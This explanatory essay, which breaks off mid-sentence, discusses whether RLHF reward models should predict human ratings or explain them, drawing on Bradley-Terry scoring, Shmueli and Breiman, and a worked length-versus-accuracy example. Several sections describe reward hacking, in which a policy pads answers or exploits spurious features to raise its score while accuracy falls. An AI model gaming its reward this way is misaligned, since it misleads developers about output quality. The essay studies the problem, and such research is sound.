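# Should Reward Models Predict Human Ratings or Explain Them?

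## What a reward model learns from human ratings

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers use these scores to train the system to produce higher-scoring outputs. They do this because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, while almost anyone can read two answers and pick one. The procedure, from collecting people's choices to training the system on the resulting scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2.

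Raters choose responses for many reasons, some of them poor, such as haste, a liking for confident prose, or a missed error. Researchers therefore disagree about what a reward model should do with these choices. It could predict new choices as accurately as possible, using any pattern that helps. Or its parts could correspond to whatever produced the choices, so that developers can tell good reasons from bad ones before training on them.

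### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Berlin Wall fell. The policy (the system in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) produces two answers. One gives only the date, 9 November 1989. The other also gives that date, then adds three paragraphs on the divided city, the muddled press conference that sent crowds to the crossings, and reunification the following year. It also dates the building of the Wall to 1963, but construction began in August 1961. A rater, one of the people whose judgments supply the data, reads both answers and picks the longer one.

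Many rating interfaces ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep the winner. Each line of preference data then records the question, the two answers, and which one won, but not why. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

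The example is invented, but the pattern is common. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a statistical model of choice to some 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two language models. Accuracy came out as the attribute that users valued most, but how much it counted depended on the prompt and varied widely from user to user. Style mattered as well, and users differed in their taste for features such as tables and length, so a long answer with a slip in it can still win over someone who likes detail. (A language model did the accuracy scoring, and random mistakes on its part would make accuracy look less important to users than it is.)

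Older and smaller studies have similar findings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusals to answer lowered people's overall scores far more than factual errors did. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and the density helped hide mistakes. This pattern is most worrying in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones and tended to do worse on safety-related criteria.

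### From choices to scores

A rater who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but the result shows why the standard method treats a choice as probabilistic.

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, r, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

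P(long preferred to short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(long) − r(short)

If the long answer scores 1.2 and the short one scores 0.2, the gap d is 1.0. Then exp(−1.0) is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater prefers the long answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater really made:

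loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the model scores the long answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2, and the rater picked the long one, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked the short one, the loss is 1.31. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 whichever the rater picked. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

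If 100 raters saw this one pair and 73 of them chose the long answer, the loss would be lowest at a score gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.0. This gap is the log-odds of the raters' split, so the scores would be the same whether those 73 valued the history or failed to notice the wrong date.

Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.2 and 100.2. The difference d is still 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change. Pairwise choices can therefore determine the differences between scores but not their level. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the fit. If an answer about the Berlin Wall scores 1.2 and a poem scores 0.8, a developer can't tell from the scores which is the better piece of work. The scores also have no natural zero above which an answer counts as good.

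In practice a hundred raters never see the same pair. On Arena each prompt gets a single vote, so the model has to pool what it learns across millions of words of different text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers take a trained language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of what may be several thousand features in the model's internal representation of the text. Fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers.

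After each comparison, training changes the weights in proportion to the winner's features minus the loser's, multiplied by the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice (0.27 here). Every feature that the long answer has more of therefore gains weight, including length, historical context and, if the model has a feature for them, false dates. One comparison is not enough to separate the effects of these features, but the model can learn to separate them if the data also include long answers with errors losing to long answers without them. Where such pairs are scarce, the model may rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with high ratings in the data without being a reason for them.

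### From scores to a policy

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the ones that score well. Left to run freely, the policy can wander into text that scores well and makes no sense. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point, and the policy maximizes

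average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. For each answer sampled from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

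The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. (A constant added to every score for a prompt drops out in the rescaling, so the missing zero does no harm at this stage.)

For simplicity, suppose the starting policy gives only the two Berlin Wall answers, each half the time. With β at 1, the score gap of 1.0 raises the long answer's share from 50% to 73%, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.2, the gap is multiplied by five, so the odds become exp(5), or about 148 to 1. The policy then gives the long answer 99.3% of the time, even though more than a quarter of raters preferred the short one. This shift raises the average score by 0.49 and incurs a penalty of only 0.13.

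Most RLHF still uses the penalty. Developers have begun to drop it where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, or where the system works as an agent with software tools. Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi, two Chinese model families, as examples in *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the book. A checking program is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. But such programs cover only a narrow part of what people want from an answer and are of little use for judging tone or helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to human feedback.

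### What the score could be a score of

The reward model described so far is trained only to make the recorded choices probable. Whether that is the right objective depends on which of at least three things the developer wants the score to measure.

- **The rating itself.** Which answer would a rater pick? The long one, 73% of the time, and a model that gives 73% is doing its work perfectly.
- **The causes of the rating.** What led the rater to pick it? Perhaps the background was welcome. Perhaps three paragraphs looked like effort, or the rater did not know when the Wall went up.
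- **The quality of which the rating is evidence.** Which answer is better, by a standard that the rater can get wrong? If accuracy matters enough, the short one is, and the vote was a mistake.

The choice among these depends partly on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, in which case a developer who spots the 1963 date can overrule the vote. They may supply evidence about some fact, in which case their votes should be weighted by how much they know. Or a representative group of them may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, which gives developers a reason to comply even when they disagree. Predicting the vote fits the third role best and the second badly, at least when raters make the same mistakes.

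Quality is a difficult target for a reward model because it is hard to measure. In *JudgmentBench*, a comparison of two ways for lawyers to grade legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that no standard of quality is available independently of a method for judging it. Agreement among raters doesn't provide one, since they may all be reacting to the same surface cues. An encyclopedia can correct a wrong date, but most of what people ask of an assistant has no such reference. Anyone who aims at quality therefore needs some account of how ratings relate to it.

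Accounts of that kind differ in what they take "explaining" a rating to mean. A model of the chooser describes how a person gets from what they want to what they pick, including mistakes. Liu and colleagues' simplest version multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater's reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the same 73% becomes evidence of a gap of 2.0, because a careless rater's choices make the difference look smaller than it is. An explanation by causal features identifies the properties of an answer that would change the choice if they alone were altered. For example, one could correct 1963 to 1961 in the long answer, keep every other word, and see whether it wins more often. An explanation by stated reasons uses either a rater's own justification or a written list of criteria.

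It can be hard to tell whether people rate an answer higher because it is longer or whether its length is incidental. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one, so for some people length, or the detail that comes with it, is a real reason to prefer an answer. Participants' requests in their other conversations also tracked how much their ratings rewarded length, but requests in the same conversation, written after the ratings, showed no detectable link.

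### What changes when a policy maximizes the score

A company that only wants to predict which answers its users will pick can rely on answer length with little risk. As long as next month's answers resemble this month's, a feature that correlates with high ratings will keep predicting them, whether or not it causes them.

Training a policy on the score breaks that condition, because the policy changes the answers. If length raises the score, answers get longer than any in the preference data, and each added paragraph may introduce another false date, so the score rises while accuracy falls. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward while the quality that developers meant the reward to track stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops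 being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect under controlled conditions. Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. A policy that hacks its reward keeps earning high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track the intended quality.

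Maximizing a reward model's score also favors answers that the model overrates. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The expected error is zero for an answer picked at random, but the model overrates the highest-scoring answer by about 2.5 points on average. With only ten answers, the figure is about 1.5, so searching through more answers makes the problem worse. Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen choices from the same source that a reward model gets right, can still be excellent, because it averages over ordinary answers, while maximizing the score moves the policy toward unusual ones.

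In the Berlin Wall case, the amount of damage depends on why the 73 raters chose as they did. If they wanted the history, a policy that gives more of it serves them, at least until the answers become tiresome. If they didn't notice that the date was wrong, training favors answers with the kind of error that raters miss, and more ratings from the same people won't reveal the problem. A reward model that only predicts their choices assigns scores of 1.2 and 0.2 in both cases, so it trains the policy the same way.

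## Explaining and predicting in statistics

Philosophers and statisticians disagreed about how prediction relates to explanation long before reward models existed. An influential 1948 account by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated the two as the same thing. In their view, anyone who knows why raters pick long answers can also predict that they will pick them. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) argues that the two aims differ in statistical practice and call for different choices at every step, from collecting data to picking the final model.

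Shmueli defines explaining narrowly, as using a statistical model to test a claim about causes. Predicting means working out the outcome for new cases. (Economists draw a related line between structural and reduced-form models.)

### Constructs and measurements

Theories are usually about constructs, which are abstractions such as trust, poverty or well-being, while data contain measurements that stand in for them. For example, a theory might be that health insurance increases demand for medical care, while the dataset records whether each person is insured and how many times they visited the doctor. In Shmueli's notation, a function F links the constructs, and the analyst fits a function f to the measurements. An analyst who wants to explain uses the measurements to try to make f match F, whereas one who wants to predict is interested in the measurements themselves and can use any f that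 forecasts them well.

In the Berlin Wall comparison, accuracy and helpfulness are constructs, while the text of the two answers and the rater's click are measurements. A developer who only wants to predict clicks can stop once f predicts them, but explaining the clicks requires f to reflect how raters respond to accuracy, which neither the text nor the click measures directly.

Shmueli draws four contrasts from this. One is between causation and association. A predictive model can use anything associated with the outcome. Shmueli's example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how users would rate films. A team from AT&T, which later shared the grand prize, found that knowing which films a user had chosen to rate improved its predictions, regardless of the scores. The contest required only accurate predictions, so it didn't matter that rating one film doesn't cause a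 person to like another.

The contest also illustrates the contrast between relying on theory and relying on data. Anyone with a theory of why people like films would start with the actors and the director. The AT&T team tried these and found that they did not improve a well-tuned model. The team got its best results by compressing the ratings into a few numbers for each user and film, numbers with no obvious meaning, and then blending many models. By contrast, an analyst testing a theory might keep a variable because the theory requires it, even if its estimated effect is statistically insignificant. A reward model built on thousands of features that no person selected relies much more on data than on theory.

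Explanatory work also deals with past observations, while predictive work deals with future ones. A model that relates air fares to the oil price on the same day may explain past fares, but it can't forecast next month's because nobody knows next month's oil price. Reward models face a similar limit. A rater's tiredness or ignorance of German history may best explain a vote, but the model can't use either to score a new answer during training, because there is no rater and its only input is text.

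The last contrast is between bias and variance. Someone who wants to explain tries above all to avoid bias, a systematic departure from the true relationship, while someone who wants to predict will accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, which means steadier estimates. This contrast has the most mathematics behind it, and it leads to the odd result that a false model can predict better than a true one.

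### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known case for putting prediction first is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman was a Berkeley statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting smog in Los Angeles and detecting chlorine in chemical samples. He described nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. One culture of statisticians assumes a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, and estimates its coefficients. The other treats the inside as unknown, looks for any function that predicts outcomes from inputs, and judges that function by its accuracy on cases not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought this had badly hurt the field.

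Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and they apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. The usual checks often fail to detect a poor match. When Breiman simulated seven-dimensional data with a known amount of curvature, standard tests rejected a linear model only when the curvature was extreme.

A model that fits the data well may still not show which variables matter. Five variables can be chosen from 30 candidates in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best one while differing on which variables are important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. It also applies to the models Breiman favored. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and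 got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Partly for this reason, Del Giudice warns researchers in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* against treating models built for prediction as explanations.

Breiman wanted explanations, or what he called "accurate information" about how inputs relate to outcomes. He thought the most accurate model was the best source of it. His example used 19 measurements from each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each case, reduced it to 12.3%.

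The most important measurements also differed between the two methods. The regression's largest standardized coefficients were for variables 7 and 11, which Breiman identifies only by number. A regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone would live. In the forest, scrambling variable 12 or variable 17 reduced accuracy the most. Using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better, because the two were highly correlated.

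This is strong evidence against trusting the coefficients of a model that barely predicts. But it doesn't show whether variable 12, variable 17, or a common cause of both contributes to patients' deaths. A doctor can use either variable for a prognosis, but before trying to lower one with a drug, the doctor needs to know which of them, if either, affects survival.

D. R. Cox made a broader version of this point in a comment published with Breiman's paper. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice for predicting under conditions like those that produced the data, as in short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of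 the underlying process. Breiman contested most of Cox's comment in his reply, but agreed with this passage.

Training a policy on a reward model puts the reward model in Cox's situation, since the training is meant to change the answers. Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac, pointed out that good results on a test sample don't guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman replied that one should gather data in the new conditions and use them to build the model. Developers can do this by collecting ratings of the new policy's answers, although each further round of training changes the answers again.

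### Why a truer model can predict worse

With unlimited data, or data free of noise, looking for the true model and looking for the best predictor may come to much the same thing. With limited, noisy data they don't. For a numerical outcome, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true relationship exactly. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction if we refit it on many fresh samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, compare bias and variance to two ways of playing darts badly. One player's darts all land close together to the left of the bull's-eye. Another's are centered on the bull's-eye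 but scattered across the board. If players are scored by squared distance from the bull's-eye, the first can easily beat the second.

Variance grows with the number of coefficients an analyst estimates, and can be large. Yarkoni and Westfall consider a sample of 50 people and 20 unrelated predictors, each correlated 0.1 with the outcome. On average, the fitted model appears to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, when the true figure is 7%. The fitted equation accounts for only 2% when applied to new people.

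It can therefore pay to leave out a variable that really does affect the outcome. Shmueli's appendix gives the exact condition for linear regression, which Wu, Harris and McAuley had proved in 2007. A model that omits q true causes predicts better than the full model when

q × noise variance > the signal that only the omitted causes carry

For one omitted cause, that signal is the part of the cause that the remaining variables can't predict, multiplied by its true effect, then squared for each observation and summed. The omission is more likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the effects are small, the sample is small, or the omitted causes are closely correlated with variables that stay in the model. At least two of these conditions occur in preference data. Ratings are noisy because raters sometimes reverse their own choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and features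 such as length and detail tend to be correlated.

### Length and accuracy

Suppose raters give each answer a numerical rating, which is simpler to analyze than a choice between two answers. The ratings depend on accuracy and not on length. Accuracy and length are both standardized to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An answer that is one standard deviation more accurate gets a rating 0.2 higher on average, and the rest of the rating is noise with a variance of 1. Longer answers also tend to be more accurate among those rated, with a correlation of 0.9.

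These raters are doing nothing wrong. They reward only accuracy, if noisily, and have no weakness for padding.

A developer has 100 ratings and considers two models, one that uses only length and one that uses both length and accuracy, which is the true cause of the ratings. Length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, so length predicts 81% of the variation in accuracy and leaves 19%. The coefficient on accuracy is 0.2, so the signal that only accuracy carries is 0.2² × 0.19 × 100 = 0.76. This is less than the noise variance of 1, so the length-only model predicts better.

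The advantage comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. Leaving out accuracy adds 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076 in squared bias, whatever the sample size. Estimating one more coefficient adds 1/n in variance, where n is the number of ratings, which is 0.01 with 100 ratings. The errors below are averages for new ratings of the same answers.

| Model | Ratings | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
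| Length only | 100 | 1 | 0.0076 | 0.010 | 1.0176 |
| Length and accuracy | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 1.0200 |
| Length only | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0076 | 0.001 | 1.0086 |
| Length and accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 1.0020 |

The fuller model wins once 0.0076 exceeds 1/n, which happens above about 132 ratings. (A model that used accuracy alone would beat both of them from the start. But to choose it, the developer would have to know already that length doesn't matter.)

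Even with unlimited ratings, the length-only model's error would be less than 1% higher than the fuller model's, because length is such a good stand-in for accuracy. A developer comparing the two on held-out ratings could easily miss the difference.

The difference shows when a policy starts to change the answers. The length-only model gives length a coefficient of 0.18 on average, which is the true effect of accuracy (0.2) times the correlation between length and accuracy (0.9). If the policy pads an answer by three standard deviations without making it more accurate, it breaks the correlation that made length useful, so the predicted reward rises by 0.54 while the true value doesn't rise.

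With only 100 ratings, a policy can exploit the fuller model too. Its estimated coefficient for length is zero on average, but the standard error is 0.23, so the estimate from any one sample is likely to be well off. A policy can exploit an error in either direction, by padding responses if the coefficient is positive and trimming them if it is negative. Moving length three standard deviations in the favored direction would gain 0.55 of undeserved reward on average, about as much as under the length-only model. With 10,000 ratings this gain falls to about 0.055, because more data reduce variance. The gain under the length-only model is still 0.54, because it comes from bias, which more data don't reduce.

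The fuller model needs only 132 ratings to become the better predictor, but it needs far more to be a safe target for training. A developer who stopped collecting data once held-out accuracy leveled off would probably stop too early.

More data help in this example because the developer has measured accuracy and because accuracy is imperfectly correlated with length. If the correlation were 0.99, the fuller model would need more than 1,250 ratings to predict better. If it were exactly 1, no number of ratings could separate the two features. If the dataset had no measure of accuracy, a million ratings would only make the estimate of the length coefficient, 0.18, more precise. This last case may be the closest to real reward models, which are not given a measure of accuracy. Accuracy must be inferred from the text, which is difficult because a false date about the Berlin Wall looks much like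 a true one.

The developer could also change the data. If people rated answers written so that length and accuracy varied independently, the fuller model would pull ahead after just 25 ratings. Shmueli notes that experiments of this kind are much the better source for causal explanation, whereas someone who wants to predict may prefer ordinary observational data if they are closer to the conditions of use. (Experiments and other causal methods rest on assumptions of their own when the data are human preferences.)

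The figure of 132 comes from a linear regression with two features and shouldn't be applied to a large neural network trained on pairwise choices. However, the network should have the same problem. A stand-in barely reduces held-out accuracy but does considerable harm once a policy optimizes against it.

### Combining the two aims

Later writers have mostly tried to combine explanation and prediction. Yarkoni and Westfall argue that psychology has produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms that have little or unknown ability to predict what people do, and that putting prediction first for a while would lead to better explanations in the long run. They still want to understand causes, and they regard large randomized experiments as the best evidence about them.

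One of their suggestions is to refit a predictive model without some group of variables and see how much accuracy it loses. Research on teenage binge drinking, for example, used this method to show that personal history was a much better predictor than biology. The method measures how much a group of variables adds to prediction, given everything else in the model. In the length and accuracy example, it would badly mislead a developer, because removing the only real cause barely changes the error.

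In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) sort research by whether it focuses on the effects of particular features or on forecasting outcomes, and by whether the situation it deals with is fixed or changes, either by itself or because somebody intervenes. In their scheme, ordinary predictive modeling forecasts outcomes for new cases from the same source as the old ones. They call for more "integrative modeling", which forecasts outcomes in situations nobody has yet observed and also estimates the effects of particular features there. It is rare, and they suggest working toward it by testing models across domains and alternating between explanatory and predictive work.

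A reward model used for training must be integrative in this sense, where the intervention is the policy's training. But held-out accuracy is a test for ordinary predictive modeling.

Shmueli had already argued that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are two dimensions, not opposite ends of one scale, and that every model has some of each. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well enough that sailors navigated by it long after astronomers had shown that its account of the heavens was wrong. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, but Shmueli counts it among the theories whose predictive accuracy can't be tested.

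Explanation and prediction can improve together, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. Adding accuracy as a second variable to the length-only model improves both when there are 10,000 ratings, although with only 100 it improves explanation and makes prediction worse.

Shmueli therefore asks researchers to report both explanatory power and predictive accuracy, whichever they were aiming for. For reward models, predictive accuracy is easier to report, since anyone with a set of unseen choices can measure it. Shmueli points out that explanatory power is usually impossible to assess in a purely predictive model, because there is no causal theory to compare the model with.

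## The case for predicting ratings

Breiman trusted whichever model predicted best, and developers of reward models can do the same. The main advantage is that anyone can check a model's predictions against ratings left out of its training. An explanation of people's ratings is harder to test, partly because people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable.

A predictive model is also useful when its assumptions are false. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a score, but real choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. No scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training still finds the closest available fit to the raters' choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, with each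 pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the three pairs are equally common, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score and has an average loss of 0.69. A model that takes both answers as input together could reach 0.61, so a developer who tested both models on unseen ratings would see that something was wrong with the first, even without knowing why the raters' preferences form a cycle.

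Prediction also tends to improve with more data and larger models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, counting the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. As the data grew, models of every size had steadily lower loss on tests that included answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the question. The largest model also kept getting better at recognizing correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, while the smallest made no progress.

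The same experiment suggests that a model can learn to rely less on a spurious feature without anyone pointing the feature out. Early in training, the model got 82% of pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second kept rising. Once a model has learned that longer answers usually win, it can reduce its loss further only by getting the exceptions right, and length doesn't help with those.

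On three test sets of open-ended preferences, however, the loss soon leveled off or rose with more data. The researchers suspect this happened because their models came to depend less on length and formatting, while many of the test labels still favored long, formatted responses. Larger models don't always predict better, either. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a power law in which a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the validation loss by about 9%. But *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of conventional reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform versions with 20 or 27 billion.

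### The danger of a wrong theory

Those who favor prediction also argue that a wrong theory of the rater can do more harm than no theory. In the Berlin Wall example, 73% of raters chose the long answer, which gives a score gap of 1.0. Suppose a developer believes that raters overvalue length by 1.5 and subtracts that amount. The short answer now scores higher by 0.5. If the raters' real bias was only 0.5, the long answer was better by 0.5, and the correction reversed a correct ranking. Testing against unseen ratings won't expose the mistake, because the developer's corrected gap of −0.5 plus the assumed bias of 1.5 is still 1.0, which predicts 73%.

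Research on inferring people's goals from their behavior has found errors of this kind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a learner that is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper chooses a pack of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one, and a robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes paying more. In the most extreme case, the learner updates strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

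Their proof uses a person who behaves oddly on exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also proved a more hopeful result. Suppose that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn against it and then back toward it, which is roughly their technical condition. Then the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. A somewhat wrong model of the person therefore does limited damage, and improving the model reduces that damage.

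Predicting ratings probably also involves a theory of the rater. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. But the wrong assumption in that experiment was the default one, that people are more likely to choose options with higher value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The finding is therefore also evidence against reading Bradley-Terry scores as a measure of what people want. Only a developer who treats the scores purely as forecasts of ratings can claim to have no theory of the rater.

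### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model doesn't even have to predict the raters' probabilities. Suppose a system writes 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the same answer on top. If r is the true score and r̂ is the model's, all that matters for any two answers is that

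(r̂(first) − r̂(second)) × (r(first) − r(second)) > 0

which means that the two differences have the same sign. Nobody can observe r, so the proposed objective, called order consistency, is the probability that the model's ordering agrees with the rater's. Measured on unseen choices from the same source, this is held-out accuracy. To get from the rater's ordering to the true one, Sun and colleagues assume that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often when the gap is larger. They then prove that a model which nearly always agrees with sufficiently reliable raters will also usually agree with the true order.

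Bradley-Terry training tries to predict how likely the long answer is to win (73%), not just that it wins. The full version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), calls this "a potentially harder problem". Bradley-Terry training also uses the difference between the two answers' scores, so swapping the answers automatically reverses the prediction.

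The alternative is to split each comparison into two examples, with the long answer labeled "winner" and the short one labeled "loser". An ordinary classifier then learns to tell winners from losers one answer at a time, and its log-odds for "winner" serve as the score. If it classifies both answers correctly, it also ranks them correctly.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes and three ways of choosing the pairs. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers. An existing reward model, used in place of people, labelled the training pairs and judged the chosen answers. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

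Human ratings are probably noisier than that. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time, as we would expect if each choice had a 20% chance of being a slip.

The runs also showed a benefit from comparing answers to different prompts, which is unusual in training data. These comparisons helped most when the answers to a single prompt were too similar for the model to learn much from them.

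But picking the best of 500 answers depends only on their order, so this test can't show whether distorted gaps between scores do harm. The gaps matter when a policy is trained with a drift penalty, because the best policy then weights each answer by exp(score/β). Tripling every score preserves the order, but when β is 1 it raises the long answer's share from 73% to 95%. Tripling β too would undo this, but no single β can undo a distortion that stretches some gaps more than others.

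The gaps between scores also matter when a policy has to trade one improvement against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer. For instance, such comparisons can't determine whether it is better to fix a factual error on one prompt or improve the style on another. Bradley-Terry gaps can't determine this either, because they measure how much raters agree rather than how much they care. If 95% of raters prefer the answer without a typo, its score is about 3 points higher, even if none of them minds the typo much.

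The argument from order therefore works for picking among finished answers to one prompt, but it is incomplete for training a policy. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses, and got better results with them than with comparisons alone. This result is compatible with predicting ratings, since a model can predict how strongly people prefer a response as well as which one they choose.

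### Predicting ratings or predicting choices

Developers can ask raters to score each answer separately or to choose between two. For a long time nobody could tell which method produced the better reward model, because no public dataset had both kinds of judgment for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one. Raters scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then chose the better of the two answers and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

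Raters' helpfulness scores mostly agreed with their direct comparisons, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' scores and the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons showed some finer differences that the scores missed.

The team trained one type of model to predict helpfulness scores by regression, minimizing squared error, and another type on the choices. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The figures below are accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons.

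| Training target | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with each loss multiplied by strength (1 to 3) | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

Regression beat ordinary Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once the pairwise model used the strength of preference. The format seems to matter less than whether training uses everything the raters said. Combining the two did best, and a further adjustment of the model's weights brought the accuracy to 94.1%. (Training on the raters' written justifications did worse than training on bare choices in the same format, 88.1% against 90.0%, though the dataset was small.)

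Regression also gives scores a fixed meaning, with 4 for a perfectly helpful answer and 0 for an unhelpful one. Pairwise choices don't determine the overall level of scores, and the best pairwise model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark.

These accuracies are probably inflated for both methods, because before training on the choices, the researchers dropped the 10% of tasks on which raters disagreed most and the 22% that averaged out to no preference. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is also only weakly linked to the quality of the policy it trains.

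### Keeping the predictor up to date

The main objection to prediction is that a predictor is reliable only near its training data, and training a policy against it moves the policy's outputs away from that data. Pukdee and colleagues prove a guarantee, but it covers only the kinds of pairs that raters compared.

More data allow a policy to move further, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

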